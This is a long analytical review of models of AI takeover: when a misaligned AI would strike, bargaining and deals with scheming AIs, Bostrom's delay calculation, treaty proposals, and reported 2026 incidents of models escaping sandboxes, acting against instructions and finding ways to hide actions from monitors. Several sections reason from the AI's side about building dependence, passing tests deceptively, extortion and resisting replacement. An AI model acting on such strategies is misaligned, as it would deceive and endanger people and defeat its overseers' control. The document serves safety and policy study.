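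Much of this dispute arises because the two sides mean different AIs. titotal is talking about the first AI that tries to take over, while Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about the first that can't lose. Both could be right if a series of failed attempts is followed by a success. They still disagree about how people would behave in the time between those two AIs. In the same online exchange about warning shots, a participant who expected gradual progress put the chance of an AI trying and failing to take over the world at only 20%, and admitted to choosing that number mostly to avoid ruling it out. The participant gave a 60% chance to an incident bad enough to be huge news, such as an AI secretly planning and carrying out a bombing, and 90% to something like embezzlement. If those guesses are roughly right, people will probably have to decide what to do based on incidents that fall short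 of an attempted takeover.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a minor disaster could still lead to a ban, and cite the invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Iraq had little to do with the 9/11 attacks, but some members of the American government already wanted to overthrow its leader and used them as an opportunity. A government that decided in advance which incidents would trigger a halt to AI development would depend less on how newspapers and AI companies explained the next one. Preparing in this way would let people make the most of the early failures that titotal predicts, and it is one of the few ways to get any use out of the ambiguous incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

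### Waiting for decades

An AI might also be far more patient than any of these models suggest. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that an AI has no limited lifespan, so a delay of several decades might not matter to it. It could spend the time earning trust and becoming part of the systems people rely on, such as power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains. People would hand over more and more decisions for convenience, and by the time the AI acted openly, they would hardly be able to resist.

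Waiting can be risky even for an AI that never ages, because a newer model can replace it. To keep the total risk below 10% over thirty years, it would need a yearly risk below about 0.35%. In the extended version of Saklakov's model, a more patient AI acts sooner because it has more future to protect. Patience makes an AI wait only if its odds of success are improving faster than its risks accumulate.

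Yampolskiy's scenario may satisfy that condition, because the risk would fall as people came to depend on the AI. If the yearly risk starts at 10% and halves every year, an AI has about an 81% chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 4% if the risk stays at 10%, and nearly all the danger comes in the first four or five years. An AI that got through those years could wait almost indefinitely with little further risk. Humans who wanted to catch it would have to do most of their checking early, before they had given it much to do and while they could still manage without it.

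But an AI in that position might have no reason to strike. Once people can't switch it off, the shutdown risk is close to zero, and Saklakov's AI would gain nothing from a takeover unless it had some further motive, such as wanting resources that people still kept for themselves. And if it had deliberately made people dependent to gain lasting control over them, then its takeover attempt began decades earlier, when it first offered to run a power grid.

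## Bargaining instead of fighting: Goldstein's model of war between AI and humanity

Saklakov's model and others like it treat the AI's peaceful alternative to takeover as fixed. But humans could improve that alternative by offering the AI enough that a risky takeover attempt would not be worth making. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein examines when such an offer could work, using a model political scientists developed for wars between states.

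### The deals both sides prefer to war

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle that war is costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. In his example, two people can share $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

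In general, let side A win a war with probability *p*, and let the war cost the two sides *a* and *b*, as fractions of what is at stake. A can expect *p* − *a* from fighting and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Both do better with a deal that gives A a share between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

If an AI has a 40% chance of winning a war against humans, and each side would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, whoever wins, then war is worth 30% of the stakes to the AI and 50% to humans. Both sides would therefore do better with any deal that gives the AI between 30% and 50%. The width of this range equals their combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war would widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

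Fearon assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over, and thinks they usually can. Even Mafia families have used lotteries to share out building contracts. He also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, though he names Hitler as a possible exception among national leaders. An AI might also like gambling. Suppose it values a share of the world at the square of the share's size, so that half is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. It would need about 55% to match what it expects from war, but humans would offer at most 50%. If it valued a share at the square root of the share's size, it would settle for 9%.

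Goldstein applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. A much stronger side has little reason to negotiate, because it would lose almost nothing in a war. The model therefore barely applies to the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, whose plan would be nearly certain to succeed.

### Misjudging the other side

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI in the example believes it has a 70% chance of winning, while humans put its chance at 40%. The AI demands at least 60% of what is at stake, humans offer at most 50%, and they fight. With these costs, no deal is acceptable to both sides if the AI's estimate of its chance is more than 20 percentage points higher than the humans' estimate.

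Fearon argues that disagreement doesn't fully explain war, because rational opponents could compare what they know. But a weak side can get a better deal by bluffing that it is strong, so neither side can take the other's word. An AI would also have trouble proving its strength. To show that it could break into a military network, it might have to reveal the flaw it would use, which people would then fix.

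Goldstein expects such misjudgements to be unusually likely between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. AIs may also interpret the same evidence differently from people. People who think of AIs as obedient tools may not even consider that they could lose. If they put the AI's chance of winning at zero, they will offer it no more than 10% to avoid a fight, but an AI that correctly estimates its chance at 40% will want at least 30%.

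### Who has reason to strike first

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning can still fight if neither can bind itself to keep a deal. This problem matters most when one of them is about to become much stronger.

Suppose humans and an AI must divide the same amount of resources this year and next, and a war this year would settle both years. The AI has a 40% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance next year. Each side would lose a tenth of one year's resources by fighting. If humans attack now, they can expect 60% of two years' resources minus that loss, or 1.1 years' worth. If they keep the peace, the AI can leave them with almost nothing next year, since they would gain nothing by fighting then. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would get only one year's worth, so they do better to attack. The AI might sincerely promise them a larger share next year, but nothing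 would make it keep the promise.

If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 70%, humans could insist on at least 0.2 next year. Together with a large enough share this year, that would be better than war. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power may cause bargaining to break down. Goldstein thinks AI could produce such shifts, through abilities that appear suddenly as developers train larger models and through AIs that improve other AIs. One of his precedents is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He adds that the rising side may foresee such an attack and strike first, although it would otherwise prefer to wait.

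An AI that expects its developers to replace it has reason to act early, as in the models of timing. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 40% now and will be zero next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 years' resources to it, and a promise of resources next year is worth nothing, because humans will have no need to keep it. Humans could still prevent war by handing over 70% of this year's resources in advance. But if the war would decide who gets ten years' resources instead of two, fighting would be worth 3.9 years' resources to the AI, more than humans could hand over this year.

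Some deals also change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, and humans weaken theirs if they let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares these cases to the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured in the 1967 war and that gives whoever holds it an advantage in the next conflict. The safety measures people most want may therefore be among the hardest to get by bargaining.

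### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes different remedies for the two kinds of failure. War games, better tests of AI abilities, research into how AIs work internally, and AIs that reason about evidence as people do would all help the two sides agree on the odds. Limits on how fast AIs improve, and a ban on AIs improving AIs, would prevent sudden shifts in power.

Better information can help both sides see that a deal is worth making, though it doesn't improve the peaceful alternative itself. It could also make a deal harder to reach, since an AI that learned it was stronger than it had thought might demand more. Limits on AI improvement make peace safer for humans, who no longer need to attack before the AI outgrows them. That makes peace safer for the AI too. But the AI may doubt that people will stop at limiting its improvement, and people may doubt that every developer will obey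 the limits. If one company hid its progress, humans would again have a reason to strike first.

Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. States at war often recognise boundaries, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because both sides have similar things to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

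Goldstein suggests creating such boundaries by giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, and publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of AI computers. A territory would make peace more attractive to an AI by giving it somewhere to pursue its goals. But it would also give the AI a base, and the AI would know that people might regret the gift and take it back.

Goldstein's last suggestion is to make AIs citizens of existing democracies or help them set up their own, since democracies rarely fight one another. Citizenship would give an AI a lawful way to get some of what it wanted. But an AI that could copy itself might soon outvote everyone else. People would have reason to take away its right to vote before that happened, so the AI might not expect to keep it.

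### Trade and legal rights

Barnett relies on the same model when he argues for giving AIs legal freedoms. He imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to produce paperclips. Theft or violence might get it imprisoned or switched off, and then it would make no paperclips. If it could own property and sign contracts, it could buy paperclips instead. He would still keep some controls on AIs.

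A critic who debated this with Barnett objected that an AI could get more paperclips if it were allowed to own property, but might get even more if it also started a pandemic. In the critic's view, most people never seriously consider such a plan because they want to fit in with those around them, and an AI may not want that. Barnett thinks people avoid antisocial plans mainly because they seldom work, and expects AIs to learn this too. Another participant pointed out that companies and states are fairly ruthless, yet laws and institutions mostly restrain them. The critic replied that companies and states are run by humans, who need breathable air.

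The critic also argues that a "negotiated solution" in Fearon's sense can be extortion. An AI might demand money for not releasing a disease, and once people had paid, it or another AI could demand much more. As AIs grew stronger, the deals would get worse for people, until the AIs offered them a painless death in return for not resisting, which both sides might still prefer to war.

Fearon's formula partly supports the critic. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and would lose only a thousandth of what is at stake by fighting, it would demand at least 98.9% and leave humans at most 1.1%. Barnett replies that AIs would create so much new wealth that humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. In an economy a hundred times larger, 1.1% would be slightly more than everything people have today. But the AI would have to keep honouring the deal as its advantage grew, and the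 formula includes no reason for it to do so.

Barnett gives two other reasons AIs might leave humans alone. Weak humans would be no more of an obstacle to AIs than hunter-gatherers are to modern states, so AIs would gain little by harming them. AIs might also adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents, because each would expect newer models to overtake it. The second reason is stronger, because hunter-gatherers have often lost their land to people who had no quarrel with them. But an AI that expected to lose its power might prefer to use it while it could.

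Salib and Goldstein's more specific proposal is to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, much as companies can. They begin with a single encounter in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack. Each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. As in titotal's example of two rival AIs, each side scores higher by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

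Rights would make peace more valuable by making repeated trade possible. An AI that can't own anything can't keep what it earns, so it gains little from trade. Suppose that with rights, years of trade would add 3,000 points to each side's payoff from peace. Peace is then worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so with these numbers each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep it too.

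The AI might not be confident that its legal rights would last. Humans would write the laws and run the courts, and a parliament that granted the rights could later repeal them. A developer could also retrain an AI until it no longer wanted to sue. The rights would be more credible if many people profited from trading with AIs and stood to lose from a repeal. People, in turn, would worry that an AI that obeyed the courts while it was weak would ignore them once it was strong.

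### Offering deals to early misaligned AIs

In 2025, researchers suggested negotiating with particular AIs before anyone changes the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a company in March 2028 that has automated software engineering with an AI, but whose safety team cannot tell whether the AI is scheming. Such an AI might help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous AIs that come later. In *Linkpost*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) summarises his proposal with two colleagues to pay misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. He expects AIs strong enough to take over to refuse. Weaker ones might accept because they have no better option, as Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* also reports.

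If an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, its chance of success determines which deals it should accept. With a 5% chance, it should accept a payment worth 20 if it thinks humans are more than 25% likely to pay. With an 80% chance, it should refuse the same payment even if it is certain they will pay. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks the case for offering deals is extremely strong because some AIs may get little extra value from vast resources. Such an AI would resemble the one in the earlier example that settles for 9%, and people could satisfy it with a tiny fraction of what they might one day own.

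But the AI has to confess first, and the company can then retrain it without paying. The same commenter suggests letting the AI consider the offer in private, since it might otherwise be afraid even to think about it. People can't be sure the AI will keep its side of the deal either, because it might confess to something minor, collect its payment and keep hiding its main plan.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) addresses the problem of trust. Proposals of this kind differ in whom the AI would have to trust. Some rely on courts to enforce an AI's claims, some on particular people to keep their word, and some on an independent foundation that would hold the money and act for the AI. A foundation would help if the AI distrusted only its developer, but the foundation's trustees would still be human. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers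 deals that a few developers, researchers or funders could start by themselves, because governments may not be interested. Such deals could begin sooner, but a small group would find it harder to guarantee a payment many years later.

AIs may eventually be better than people at making believable promises. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post mainly about deals between AIs, describes a scenario in which AIs commit to bargaining programs that others can verify. Humans can't show anyone a program that settles how they will behave, so AIs might find one another easier to trust. But firm commitments can prevent a deal. If one side has bound itself to accept no less than 50% of what is at stake and the other no less than 70%, neither can back down.

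### Would a victorious AI kill people?

Once an AI has won, humans have nothing left to bargain with, and their survival depends on what the AI wants. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would use the energy stored in living things as well as the sun's, since it needn't choose between them. It wouldn't keep people as trading partners either, because it could turn their matter into better ones. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this.

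The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover is more like 50% than 99%. He estimates that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable would probably delay its expansion by about a month rather than a year. Most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources, which for all of humanity is about $100 a year, on preserving the environment or sparing people they hardly care about. Even a very slight preference for or against keeping humans alive could therefore determine whether the AI kills them.

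Christiano's estimates also weaken the argument about survivors. He says an advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards per person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. These arguments are convincing for an AI with an economy spread across space. But an AI that had only just won, with few machines and people still in control of some laboratories, would have much more to fear from a rival superintelligence. Christiano agrees that a weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, to carry out threats or because it had no other way to make itself safe. He thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is a war between AIs, in which a few days' head start could matter more to them than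 people's lives.

Soares answered that he had not thought much about this and was arguing only about an AI that didn't care at all. He expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doubts there would be long wars over resources. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but thinks it might replace us with a version it liked better, which he counts as killing us. He doesn't rule out a small future for humanity in some corner of the universe. A third participant first estimated a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered the estimate to about 20%.

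Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an AI would care about people even slightly, and nobody in the exchange had evidence from an AI that could take over. Christiano's figures are also guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for resources alone to give a secure AI a strong reason to kill everyone.

The answer also affects how much people should concede beforehand. In the first example, humans would concede up to 50% of what is at stake to avoid a war. If they expected defeat to mean extinction, and counted that as a further loss equal to half of what is at stake, they would concede up to 70%. But if the AI would kill them anyway once it was strong enough, the larger concession would only delay their deaths.

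## How long humans should delay: Bostrom's calculation and the case for a halt

People can bargain with a powerful AI only after somebody has built it. They could also delay building it until they know better how to make it safe, but if the AI would have cured diseases in the meantime, a delay leaves people sick for longer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a delay is still worthwhile. Although he has long warned of AI takeover, he concludes that people alive today should often accept a high risk of catastrophe, and that the best delay is usually months or years, not decades.

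### A dangerous operation

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill him. Bostrom rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might prevent most of those deaths.

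Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work, along with stranger questions such as whether AIs have interests that matter.

In the simplest version, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

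(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%.

Nearly all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

### How long to wait

The choice becomes more realistic when people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before launch, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage every year. If *P* is the risk that remains after a delay of *t* years, his assumptions give the average person an expected

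40(1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *P*)

years of life. The first term counts the years people live during the delay. The second counts the years after launch, for those who survive both the delay and the launch.

If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once gives the average person a life expectancy of 700 years. In Bostrom's calculation, the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and although about 21% of people have died while waiting, average life expectancy has risen to 910 years. If people wait for 20 years, the risk falls to 6%, but so many have died that the average drops back to about 813 years.

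The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* repeat this for other starting risks and rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
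| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. When progress is slow, people die during the wait for almost no benefit, and when it is very fast, most of the benefit comes early. At a 50% risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

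The constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The current 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. At 0.8%, the best delay in the example would be nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The rate would rise as today's population aged, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the best delay is probably between those two figures.

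If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, the best delay in the example grows to 11.3 years, because distant centuries count for less. If life after launch is also twice as good, the best delay shrinks to 6.7 years. Few people would bet their remaining life on a coin toss to double it, and when Bostrom then allows for this, the delay becomes 8.4 years.

### Fast to the harbour, slow to dock

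Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly once researchers can study the dangerous system itself instead of weaker ones, and then to bring diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, then much more slowly. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after the system is ready is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 20%.

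If people could also choose how soon to build the system, their best option in this scenario would be to build it immediately instead of in five years, then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also considers safety tests, which let people launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In the same scenario, but with people unsure of the starting risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

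Bostrom's model makes a misaligned AI too easy to catch. It assumes that a system with an 80% risk of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, as though it made no effort to pass. Suppose people think a system is equally likely to have an 80% risk or a 5% risk. By Bostrom's rule, one passed test should lower their estimate of the risk from 42.5% to 18%. But if the dangerous system recognises tests and always passes them, the estimate should stay at about 43%. An AI preparing a treacherous turn would behave this way, and it would be in the laboratory during the months when Bostrom expects the fastest progress.

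### Whose lives count

One critic noticed that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. If superintelligence killed 97% of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years each, average remaining life would be 42 years, slightly more than the current 40. Most people would find this exchange monstrous, but it counts as an improvement in the simple model, which compares only averages and so can justify almost any number of deaths if the survivors live long enough.

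People would also disagree about the timing. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than the young and comfortable. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, the best launch date is earlier.

Leaving out future generations has a larger effect. If everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards, and a delay of a few decades is short compared with the whole future of humanity. Bostrom notes that in work published in 2003 he found that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delays lower the risk of extinction. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says that concern for existing people may be only one part of a more plausible ethical view.

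The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fits the scenarios in which Bostrom concludes that people should hurry to build the system. But Bostrom also wants a pause before anyone uses it, and he says that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

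### If the operation kills the patient

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument about lost benefits. They agree that superintelligence could cure cancer and ageing, and that never building it would be a tragedy. But they think a rushed superintelligence would kill the people its developers hoped to save, so those people would lose nothing if it were postponed.

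This is true if catastrophe is certain, and less true as the risk falls. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. If a successful superintelligence prevented all of them, launching it a year earlier would save an expected 31 million people at a 50% risk of catastrophe, and about 600,000 at 99%. But at either risk, the launch would also be expected to kill billions.

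Bostrom's own model gives long delays if the risk is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. If the risk of catastrophe is 99% and research reduces it by 1% a year, people should wait 35.5 years under this model, and with no progress they should never launch. So the two sides disagree less about the arithmetic than about how likely a catastrophe is and how quickly research can reduce that risk.

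Yudkowsky and Soares also think the sick have better options. Medical research can continue without superintelligence, and narrow AI tools can speed it up. People dying now could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them, though nobody has yet been revived this way. Bostrom partly agrees. He says that if people became confident that other research would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live that long.

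They also object that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying or their families whether they want to put the families in danger for a possible cure. Calculating life expectancy can't resolve this objection.

### The proposed halt

The governance team at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

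The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a little below the scale of several well-known models of 2025, and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with its approval and monitoring. To enforce this, governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

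Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger does today. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, and the coalition could respond to violations with sanctions or stronger measures.

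The halt would last until the danger had passed. It could end, for example, once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of this kind and agree on which methods work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the plan's weaknesses. The political will for it doesn't exist, so they suggest starting with smaller steps. A country might run a secret project, and leaders who suspected one might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. The plan might also fail if somebody found a way to build dangerous AI with far fewer chips. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

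The advocates of a halt consider even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against far less likely and far smaller disasters. In Bostrom's model, a 10% risk justifies waiting only if research lowers it by more than about 20% a year. His conclusion would be much closer to theirs if the model counted future generations.

They also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom would wait until the dangerous system exists, because safety research should go fastest then. Scher and colleagues would stop before anyone trains it, because once it exists, people would have to control every use of it as well as further training, and because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Stopping before training is safer if people can't contain the system they want to study, but researchers would then have to solve alignment using weaker models,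 which may not show the problems that matter most.

### Where the reliability of a plan matters

Bostrom starts from a single figure for the risk of catastrophe. For a takeover by one AI, we can calculate that risk by multiplying three probabilities: that a misaligned AI is in a position to act, that it then tries to take over, and that it succeeds. With illustrative values of 20%, 50% and 90%, the risk is 9%. If the AI's plan has only a 30% chance of success, the risk falls to 3%. Neither result includes other disasters, such as people using AI to make weapons.

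Whether humans should delay at all can depend on this difference. If safety work halves the risk every year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 17 months at 9% and no delay at 3%.

A less reliable plan may also make the AI less willing to try. If the chance of success fell from 90% to 30%, and the chance of an attempt therefore fell from 50% to 20%, the risk would be 1.2%. But people will build more than one AI, and small risks from each can add up to a large one.

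Delay helps only if it lowers at least one of the three chances. Researchers can use the time to find and correct misaligned systems, governments can offer AIs a better peaceful alternative, and everyone can strengthen the defences a takeover would have to overcome. Modest reductions in each chance combine, so if the three fell from 20%, 50% and 90% to 15%, 40% and 70%, the overall risk would drop from 9% to about 4%.

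The value of defences depends on whether near-certain takeover plans are possible. In Bostrom's model, if the risk is 9%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 6.8%. Suppose people spend the year on defences such as those Buterin describes. If these cut the AI's chance of success from 90% to 60%, the risk falls to 6% and the delay is worthwhile. If the AI is so strong that its chance falls only to 85%, the risk is still 8.5%, and people would have done better to launch at once or spend the year on alignment. Those who expect an AI's plan to work whatever people do should therefore put nearly all their effort into preventing any misaligned AI from ever being in a position to try.

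### How a delay could do harm

If people wait and change nothing, the risk stays at 9% and the deaths from disease continue. The risk may even rise if the developer keeps improving the system in private or the AI acts early to avoid being replaced.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might continue in secret, in less careful countries or in the military. If computer chips kept improving during a ban on training, AI might leap ahead when the ban ended, leaving people no practice with intermediate systems. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. A pause meant to be short could become permanent.

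A pause by one country is especially risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If that company were less careful, the chance of a misaligned AI in a position to act might be 40% instead of 20%. With the other two chances still at 50% and 90%, the risk would double from 9% to 18%.

The fear of losing a lead is also dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to build advanced AI first could be overtaken anyway, start a war, or lose control of the AI. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they want the United States to improve safety alone and with others. If they are right, a careful country has more time than talk of a race suggests.

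### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. These pauses were far shorter than those Bostrom and Scher's team discuss, but they show what a developer can do during a pause.

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios reported a two-week halt to some of the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

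The second pause followed another escape, on 20 September. OpenAI had already cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training and given them a stored copy of the web, but a model got out through a configuration mistake. OpenAI stopped frontier training and set teams of its own agents to look for other weaknesses. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that isolate agents, and hidden channels through which agents could communicate. OpenAI fixed what it could and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

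The pause has ended, but the internet ban continues. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI will keep the ban until it thinks its safeguards are adequate. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to set out structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before each stage from training to release, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back.

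Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes cases in which Anthropic's models ran commands on a university's server and submitted forms on live websites against instructions. In October, Anthropic also restricted internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and began to fix or remove training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions. The article gives no date for the return of the paused environments.

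Most of OpenAI's repairs make a model less likely to succeed if it tries to escape. Anthropic's changes to its training environments are closer to correcting the models themselves. The benefits of delay in Bostrom's calculation depend on both kinds of work, because containment alone would leave a misaligned AI that could exploit the next security mistake.

At 170,000 deaths a day, 11 days is about 1.9 million deaths. If the September pause postponed a successful superintelligence by 11 days, and the risk of catastrophe was 50%, the pause needed to lower that risk by only about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile in Bostrom's model. Finding so many ways out of the training environment could easily have lowered the risk that much, but nobody has measured the effect. Outside checks are also incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)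 reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate review earlier in the year, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
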